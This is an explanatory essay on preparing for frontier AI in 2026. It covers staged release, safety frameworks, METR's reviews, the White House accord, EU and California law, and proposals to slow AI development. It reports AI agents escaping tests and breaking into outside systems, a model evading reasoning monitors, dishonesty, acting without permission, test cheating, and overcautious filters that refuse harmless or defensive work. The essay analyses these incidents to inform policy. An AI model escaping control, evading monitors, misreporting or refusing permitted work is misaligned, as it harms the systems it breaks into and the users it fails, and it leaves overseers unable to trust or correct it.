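Staged release is a compromise in which the developer first opens a model to selected users, fixes the problems they find, and then widens access. In a trial of a million tasks, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would appear about ten times before the model reached everyone.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners this way in April, which gave Firefox's developers a head start on fixing security bugs.

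People outside the group chosen to use a model may need it too. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, American AI tools refused to help the company defend itself, so it turned to a Chinese model, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI's AI models escaped a safety test and hacked Hugging Face*. The tools' safeguards couldn't reliably distinguish defenders from attackers. OpenAI has a programme that lets approved defenders use its models for security work, but Hugging Face was only accepted into it after the attack.

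Restricted access can also keep out safety testers. In September AISI said that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* states that the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. AISI has since begun testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon.

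The restrictions also sometimes fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that unauthorised users got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. Staged release therefore gives defenders limited time, and its value depends on how much they fix before other models catch up. It doesn't protect against harm during testing, since OpenAI's research model did its damage without having been released to anyone.

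### Was competition to blame?

OpenAI and Anthropic don't list competition among the causes of these incidents, but neither company has much reason to volunteer it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, accused the industry as a whole of putting competition before safety, but he didn't explain how the tests went wrong.

OpenAI's July restart looks most like haste. The company resumed testing within days of an outage its own agents had caused, before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing. When it disclosed the break-in, OpenAI (2026) said its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". A company in a close race therefore has a reason to go without such controls until something goes wrong. Still, OpenAI blames poor communication between teams, which is also common in organisations without rivals.

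Anthropic's incidents are harder to blame on haste. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open, so neither chose to accept that risk to save time. Anthropic says that checking every connection beforehand and watching the tests live could have prevented the break-ins. Competition may help explain why the two companies did neither, but nothing they have published shows that it did. Meta has said too little for anyone to judge its case.

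AISI allowed internet access to make its tests realistic, and it underestimated what the agents would do. Commercial competition can't explain the incident, because the institute has no product to sell. Slowing the race would give testers more time to build secure sandboxes, but they could still misjudge a new model.

### A quantum computer used in secret

Testing a quantum computer is much safer than testing an advanced AI system, because a quantum computer runs the program its operators give it. A team can try Shor's algorithm on keys it made itself without harming anyone, even if the algorithm breaks every key.

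A quantum computer that can break RSA would be more dangerous if its owner kept it secret than if it were released publicly. After a public release, customers could attack other people's keys if the builder let them, but everyone still using RSA would also learn that it was no longer safe.

| | Frontier AI model | Code-breaking quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Can harm outsiders if the sandbox fails | Harmless on the tester's own keys |
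| Use inside the organisation | Can damage systems or disable safeguards | Can expose other people's secrets for years |
| Public release | Spreads both mistakes and misuse | Spreads misuse, but warns everyone to switch |

Staged release would do little for defenders against a quantum computer, because a bank can replace RSA without ever using one.

A secret quantum attack would also leave its victims with almost nothing to investigate. AI break-ins usually leave traces, but somebody has to look for them. When Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations from its July report, it could at first reach only two, and neither had noticed that Claude had been in its systems.

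## What does readiness for more capable AI consist of, and does it hold?

AI companies set out most of their readiness planning in frontier safety frameworks, which each company writes for itself. A framework describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the company intends to take before using or releasing one. Outside reviewers, a White House agreement and a few laws now add some pressure, but neither American nor European law requires a company to get permission before releasing a new model.

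### How a frontier safety framework works

A framework usually has four parts:

- A capability threshold is an ability that would create a serious new danger, such as giving someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon.
- Tests show whether a model has reached the threshold or is getting close.
- Safeguards are what the company owes once a model crosses the threshold, such as filters on its answers or better protection against theft.
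- A named person or committee decides whether the tests and safeguards are good enough to go ahead.

Anthropic went through these steps in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its tests couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold for biological weapons, so the company released it with filters against dangerous questions and tighter security around the model's files. This was a fairly easy case because the danger came mainly from customers and Anthropic could add the filters without delaying the release for long.

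OpenAI uses two risk levels, High and Critical. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in November 2026 OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks. It was also the first released OpenAI model to reach High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet, so even a Critical rating doesn't prevent release. In some tests the model was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, which weakened one of the safeguards as OpenAI was coming to rely on them more.

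### A threshold that Anthropic both met and didn't meet

Anthropic has another threshold, which it reaches when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Testing a model can't measure this effect, because it depends on how fast the company would have moved without AI.

METR, a California non-profit that measures what AI models can do, used about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found they were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of AI. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

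A threshold of 2 is well inside that range, so the estimate can't show which side of it Anthropic is on. It also matters how much of the speed-up AI caused. If the pace doubled but AI accounted for only three fifths of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.6 times its earlier level.

Anthropic gave different answers on consecutive days about whether the threshold had been met. Its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, concluded that the model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November the company told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (*Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026) points out that both answers can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. But a threshold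 can't reliably trigger safeguards unless the company decides beforehand which answer counts.

The warning may also have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, Anthropic took almost four months to announce it. At double the previous pace, about eight months' worth of progress would have happened in that time.

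Anthropic's obligations once the threshold is crossed are less clear. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes the current framework as a plan that the company can change at any time. Its firmest parts are a risk report every three to six months, a roadmap of safety goals, and points at which senior executives, the board or a separate trust that helps choose the board can veto a big advance in capability.

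On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model from November until at least January, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Because Amodei called the delay proactive, a way of holding the company to a higher standard, outsiders can't use it to predict what Anthropic would do the next time it crosses a threshold.

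### Promises that depend on rivals

Version 3 of Anthropic's framework, from February 2026, dropped the company's promise not to go ahead with a model if doing so would be dangerous. The main change, according to thezvi's earlier post on the policy, is that Anthropic may release a potentially unsafe model if another company has already released one. Anthropic argued that keeping to the old principle while competitors went ahead would not make the world safer. It now publishes one list of what it plans to do and another of what it thinks the whole industry should have to do.

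OpenAI had added a similar condition in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision, and check that relaxing the requirements didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks.

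Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also says that the company's use of some protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. In September 2025 the company extended the framework to models that could manipulate people on a large scale or might resist being shut down. All three companies have broadened or rewritten the list of dangers they plan for, but they have left themselves room to do less if their rivals do less.

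These conditions make some sense for misuse. If a criminal can already get help with a weapon from one company's unfiltered model, filters on a second company's model prevent less harm. They make much less sense for misalignment. A model that might sabotage its developer's work is dangerous inside that company whatever its rivals have released, so a competitor's carelessness doesn't justify using it with fewer precautions.

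If each developer's promise holds only while its rivals keep theirs, one careless company can also release all the others from their promises. Thezvi adds that people relied on Anthropic's old promise when they made important decisions, and that breaking it makes future agreements between companies and governments harder to trust. He credits Anthropic, though, with admitting the change openly and in advance.

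In October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included version 3 in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. In a reply reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. He says the company's strategy is to raise standards across the industry by showing that it can build AI responsibly, and that this works much better if the company is at the frontier. A promise that might force Anthropic to fall behind would conflict with that strategy.

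Amodei also lists safety measures that cost the company money. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June. Its biological filters block so many harmless questions that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise looser ones. Anthropic made some of these sacrifices after it had weakened its promise. The advertising also shows the pressure on companies to relax their rules, because those with strict filters lose customers to those with lenient ones.

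### What METR made of Anthropic's evidence

A framework that relies on a company's judgement needs someone outside the company to check it. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports three times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

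Anthropic's next report, *Risk Report* (2026), from August, makes a more elaborate case about misalignment. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed, and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It also argues that if a model were misaligned after all, monitoring and security would probably prevent a catastrophe in many cases. The report includes Claude's review of the argument.

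On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

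This reassurance is only temporary, because limited ability is the one protection that disappears as the models improve. Two weeks later, METR published its estimate that they were improving about twice as fast as before. Without that protection, Anthropic would have to rely on the alignment training and safeguards that the reviewers found least convincing.

The reviewers' independence had limits too. For the October review, they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication or remove any part of the text. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. In November METR had far more access, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version of the 100-page study. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of Anthropic's framework, said that publishing the details would have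 shown competitors how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the public has to take METR's word for conclusions that METR would rather have supported in full.

METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Its larger weakness is that it can criticise a report but can't stop a release. Anthropic did respond to the criticism in May by revising its report, and has since agreed to give METR's evaluators more access.

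### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term that Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Five of the companies develop AI models: Anthropic (represented by Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), OpenAI (Greg Brockman) and xAI (Elon Musk). The sixth was the chip designer Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed for it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that they agreed each company should have:

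1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
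4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law.

The best argument for the accord is that it sets a common minimum standard for competitors. A company that already pays for auditors and monitoring is at less of a disadvantage if its rivals have promised to pay for them too. xAI signed the same text as Anthropic, although its Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of Gray Swan's test runs. Basu reports that David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

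Trump described the commitments as "morally binding", but the accord has no penalties or means of enforcement, according to NDTV Profit (2026). It doesn't specify who chooses the outside auditors or what standards they should apply. It also has no deadlines or limit on how fast companies may develop AI, which is why it doesn't slow the race in Gan's model. Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, responded by calling Trump unserious about the risks of AI.

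The missing standards may matter more than the missing penalties. The auditors have to judge whether a company's controls work, but the companies haven't agreed how strong those controls should be. A company could pass an audit with a weak monitor by showing that it works as designed.

Basu reports that on the day of the signing, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The second and fourth layers are a sensible response to that kind of failure because they give warnings another route to the board. But the directors can still ignore them, and outsiders may never find out, since the companies didn't promise to publish their auditors' findings.

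### What the law requires before a release

The European Union has the strictest binding rules. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The toughest requirements cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train. Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

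Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a company doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on safety, while Meta declined. Those that signed also agree to give the Commission a safety framework and a report on each new model.

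California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and with each new frontier model they must publish a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims but does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

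California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation. NDTV Profit puts OpenAI's yearly revenue at nearly $70 billion, so the company takes in $1 million in less than eight minutes. A European penalty of three per cent of that revenue would be about $2.1 billion, which is a far stronger deterrent.

SB 53 makes a company's promises legally binding, but the company still writes them. Calvin complains that Anthropic responded with a separate "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its main policy and contains nothing binding about the use of models inside the company. Amodei defends this, too, as necessary flexibility. If Calvin is right, the law does least about internal use, which is where OpenAI's agents escaped and where AI increasingly helps to build its successors. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less in any document that a court might enforce.

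The American government has plans for testing AI, but outsiders can't easily judge them. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but decided not to release it publicly. Some secrecy may be useful, because a developer who had seen the tests could train a model to pass them. But NIST chose its post-quantum standards publicly, which let cryptographers everywhere attack the candidates and helped eliminate the weak ones.

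### How it compares with preparing for a quantum computer

| | Quantum computers and encryption | More capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Known threat | Yes: Shor's algorithm breaks RSA and elliptic curves | Partly: companies name several dangers but revise the thresholds |
| Tested replacement | Yes: post-quantum methods are already in everyday use | No: filters, monitors and alignment training reduce the risk |
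| Date | Yes: 2030 and 2031 for important US federal systems | A few goals that companies set for themselves |
| Measure of progress | Yes: the share of systems and connections that have switched | Test results that are hard to interpret |
| Someone in charge | A named official in each US agency | Named people in some companies, who can also help change the rules |

The most serious gap is that AI developers have no tested equivalent of post-quantum encryption to install. An organisation that replaces RSA with ML-KEM removes a known weakness, and cryptographers can estimate how much computing power the best known attack on ML-KEM would take. AI developers can make a model refuse dangerous requests, monitor it and keep it away from important systems, but nobody can calculate how likely these measures are to all fail at once.

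Progress on AI safety is difficult to measure for a related reason. Cloudflare can count the connections that use post-quantum encryption, but an AI company usually measures safety with tests it wrote itself. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that a safety claim "is only as sound as the eval behind it". Scores can change when the possible answers are reordered. A model that refuses every question about suicide scores well on a test that counts refusals, even though it fails the people who need help.

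Deadlines make less sense for some AI risks than for encryption. Companies can't promise to solve alignment by 2030 the way an agency can promise to replace its certificates, because nobody knows whether the research will succeed. They could instead set conditions, such as not training a stronger model until outside reviewers are satisfied with the evidence about the last one. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its own progress, but this condition leaves the company to judge for itself whether it has made enough.

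When a danger is specific, AI companies can plan for it much as governments plan for quantum computers. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal to build a system that finds ways around its filters against chemical and biological weapons. The system had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the deadline as 1 January 2027 and records that the company met the goal on 6 October. The goal addressed a known threat and had a deadline and a measurable standard, although Anthropic itself assessed whether the system met that standard.

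Anthropic reported in November that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems, but that figure doesn't show how many remain. By contrast, an agency with a complete inventory knows how many of its systems still use RSA. Most American agencies are also behind and don't have such an inventory yet, but they at least know what it would contain.

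## Can competitors agree to slow down?

In the second half of 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that the industry should slow down. They called this pacing: slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. By early December they had not announced a common limit on speed.

### The July letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

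In an open letter, employees of major AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented this as a demand to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports more precisely that the signatories wanted the tools to exist in case a slowdown became necessary. OpenAI itself endorsed the letter, saying in a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

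A company gives up little by supporting work on ways to slow AI development, because nothing changes until somebody uses them. Using them is harder because companies face what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down rather than all race, but each does better still by racing while the others slow down.

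OpenAI nevertheless took some steps alone. In August it paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary slowdown with rivals.

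### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* came out the next day. In it, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The Hugging Face break-in had also shown him how a large group of misaligned agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

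Other people had called for a pause in 2023. Amodei thinks it would have achieved little then, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or break into anything. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which can overlap:

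1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, and take seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

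Altman agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

Musk's version leaves out the most important part of the plan. Amodei worries mainly about models that help build their successors inside the company, which they can do whether or not the public has access to them.

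### Trump refuses and China objects

President Trump rejected the idea the day after the essay appeared. Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development* reports that he accepted that "we can put guardrails" but said people were raising dangers that wouldn't happen. On 14 September he phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference, and called the warnings "a hoax". The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* also quotes David Sacks telling the companies to slow down if they were frightened, but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

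The Chinese government objected to a different part of the essay, where Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous and that the United States should keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called such talk fearmongering that would disrupt global cooperation on AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

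Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised the problem in WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while denying it computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington later that month. They agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. For example, if an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese power stations, the US government could explain that nobody had ordered the attack.

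The US-China communication channel for AI incidents doesn't limit what either country builds. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi spoke about keeping AI under human control, which is compatible with a slowdown but doesn't commit China to one.

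### What the companies did that autumn

Amodei's company, Anthropic, released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after his September essay, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Dianne Penn, a manager at Anthropic, defended the timing to CNBC: "We called for pacing, not pausing."

OpenAI showed more restraint later in September. It paused training on its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest than its predecessor about its actions and more likely to act without permission. Thezvi suggested in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic reciprocate by releasing no stronger model until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. That would have tested whether one company's caution could encourage another's without a formal agreement.

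It didn't happen that way. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and gave vetted organisations access to Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's cancellation was also a weak signal to rivals, because Altman described it as a normal decision not to ship a model that would have been bad for users.

### The November plan

Amodei published a sequel on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for a law, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises:

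- Companies must assess the risks before they train an advanced model or start using it internally.
- Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company.
- A powerful new model must wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before it helps to develop a more advanced one.
- Companies must meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

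The waiting period is the most unusual of these. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the chain reaction under control. During the wait, researchers can study the new model and keep building its successor with older tools.

The effect depends on how much AI is helping, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a company would need 120 days to build its next model with its existing tools. A new model doubles the speed of that work in one case and makes it 12 times as fast in the other.

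| Wait before the new model can help | Days to build the next model if work is twice as fast | Days if work is 12 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 10 |
| 14 days | 67 | 23 |
| 60 days | 90 | 65 |
| 90 days | 105 | 93 |

With a 60-day wait, the company does half the work at the old speed. The other half takes 30 days if the new model doubles the speed, or 5 days if it makes the work 12 times as fast. A wait therefore has a modest effect while AI is a useful assistant and a much larger one when AI does almost all the work. Real companies would gain less from a faster model than in the table, because they must also wait for their chips to finish training runs.

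Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, with an exception for safety work. In the first case, this delays the company by only a week per model, so for now it mostly shows that such a rule can work. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

The company gave up more by delaying its next model. It put off pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

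Freedom Bunker points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, which said the purpose was to protect the model from theft. Freedom Bunker also quotes a critic who accused the company of missing its schedule and rebranding the delay as moral restraint. Better security is a good reason to wait, whatever Anthropic calls it, but outsiders can't tell how fast the company would otherwise have gone.

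Its rivals kept releasing models. On 4 November the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 0.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. On 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth Gemini 4 model of the autumn. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei most wants to slow.

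### How could anyone check?

A company that promises a 60-day wait could secretly put its new model to work on the first day. Rivals would see only that the next model came out early, which could also mean that the company's researchers had done well. To address this, Amodei proposes embedding evaluators within companies. There is a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's own staff.

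An evaluator at an AI company could talk to the engineers, examine the training process, and read internal records to see which models the company had used to develop the successor and when. A tester who receives only the finished model can't see how the company made it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's claim that evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". In Fudenberg and Koh's model, finding out quickly that a rival has cheated makes it easier for both companies to keep pacing development.

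Anthropic and OpenAI have both let evaluators in, but thezvi writes that neither gives them the full access of an employee, because companies want to protect their trade secrets. Evaluators who are there by invitation have to accept such limits or leave. Bank supervisors have legal powers, and evaluators would need similar ones to insist on seeing something a company wanted to hide.

Inspection alone isn't enough, because evaluators who discovered a dangerous model would need the company to be able to stop it. Representative Ted Lieu made this point when he asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents, "now and in the future" (The Tribune, *It doesn't go nearly far enough*, 2026).

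Companies would also have to agree on what to measure. A waiting period requires only dates and a definition of a much stronger model, but a limit on capability requires a common scale. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). OpenAI calls it the closest thing to a model's IQ and has published its own progress, even though competitors could learn from the disclosure. The company wants to set thresholds on this scale. Developers reaching the first threshold would have to show that they can still monitor their models.

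Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is hard to use alone as a speed limit. A model can become a much better hacker through later training, or by working with many copies of itself, without its perplexity improving much. OpenAI recognises part of this problem and would combine perplexity with other tests. Its proposal is still useful because it would give rivals a number to compare. OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards.

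### Would an agreement be legal?

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. If three carmakers agreed to delay their new cars by three months, prosecutors would probably treat them as a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made the same objection more bluntly, telling AI companies to police themselves without a cartel.

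AI companies that agree to slow down might violate antitrust law even if their motive is good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from competing on price for contracts. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court rejected this argument because antitrust law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

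The best solution is a law that sets the pace for everyone, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring with each other. Companies can legally lobby together for such a law. They can also cooperate on safety tests more easily than on release dates, because a shared test doesn't have to limit what anyone sells. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

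Sacks is right that a company doesn't need permission to slow down alone, and Anthropic's delay shows that a company can do so. But in Gan's model, a single company that holds back achieves only about a quarter of the improvement that a common limit would bring.

### What if China doesn't join?

The strongest argument against an American speed limit is that it would bind only American companies. In the table's first case, a 60-day wait delays each new model by 30 days. If Chinese developers were six months behind and kept their present speed, six such delays would use up the American lead. If AI made research 12 times as fast, which is when the wait would be most needed, each delay would be 55 days and the lead would be gone after just over three delays.

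The rule would also need to cover releases. Otherwise, an American company could sell access to its new model while waiting to use it for its own research, and a Chinese developer could start using the model first.

Amodei replies that the United States has a big enough advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it can hold China back in other ways, including chip controls. Chinese developers would probably slow down too if they had fewer American advances to copy, as ChinaTalk's estimates suggest. A limited slowdown is therefore less risky than the calculation above implies, though an unlimited one would still be unsafe.

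A lasting agreement would need to include China, and the chip controls make one harder to reach, though not impossible. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles in 1972, while Western countries were still restricting sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. Both governments wanted to avoid a nuclear war even though neither trusted the other. Xi's government has a similar reason to worry about losing control of AI, because a system that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would threaten China first.

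But while satellites could count missile silos, they can't see what the chips in a data centre are calculating. To verify an agreed pace of development, two governments would need inspectors inside each other's companies or some technical way to monitor the chips. The tools the July signatories asked for would be most valuable for this verification.

### Who would gain from the rules?

A leading company that asks for limits invites suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei said so. Karpf doesn't think the industry should be trusted to regulate itself. Sacks called Amodei's essay "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep newer rivals out. He also suggested that these companies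 wanted to reduce their risk of being sued.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes the best version of this argument in remarks reported by Freedom Bunker. Le Pogam argues that only companies with large legal teams could help write such rules, and that a regulator with the power to stop AI models would be a single point of failure. He says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would regulate it. An official could delay a company that had offended the president, or approve a friend's model too easily.

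Parts of Amodei's proposal fit poorly with the capture theory. He opposes broad federal preemption, which would stop states from passing stricter laws, and says companies should remain liable for harm even if they comply with the new rules. Anthropic's own waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier. If a law worked the same way, it would delay the leader and let a company in fifth place catch up. Trump's objection also contradicts Sacks's, since Trump said the regulations would drive the companies that wanted them into bankruptcy.

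Audits and evaluators would still cost a small developer proportionately more than a large one, so a fair law would exempt companies that aren't near the frontier. Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer. Congress could reduce the danger by setting the length of the wait in the law and letting courts review any extension, but the rules would then be slower to adapt to changes in the technology.

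### The case for a ban

Other critics think Amodei asks for far too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Representative Ro Khanna wants to stop AI from improving itself and to impose criminal penalties on developers whose systems break the law. On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies.

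The strongest argument from supporters of a ban is that extra time helps only if researchers use it to solve the problem. A wait of 60 to 90 days is useful only if people can learn in that time whether a model is safe. If nobody knows how to control a system much more intelligent than its makers, a series of short waits would only delay a company from building one. A ban would require developers to show that control is possible before they continue.

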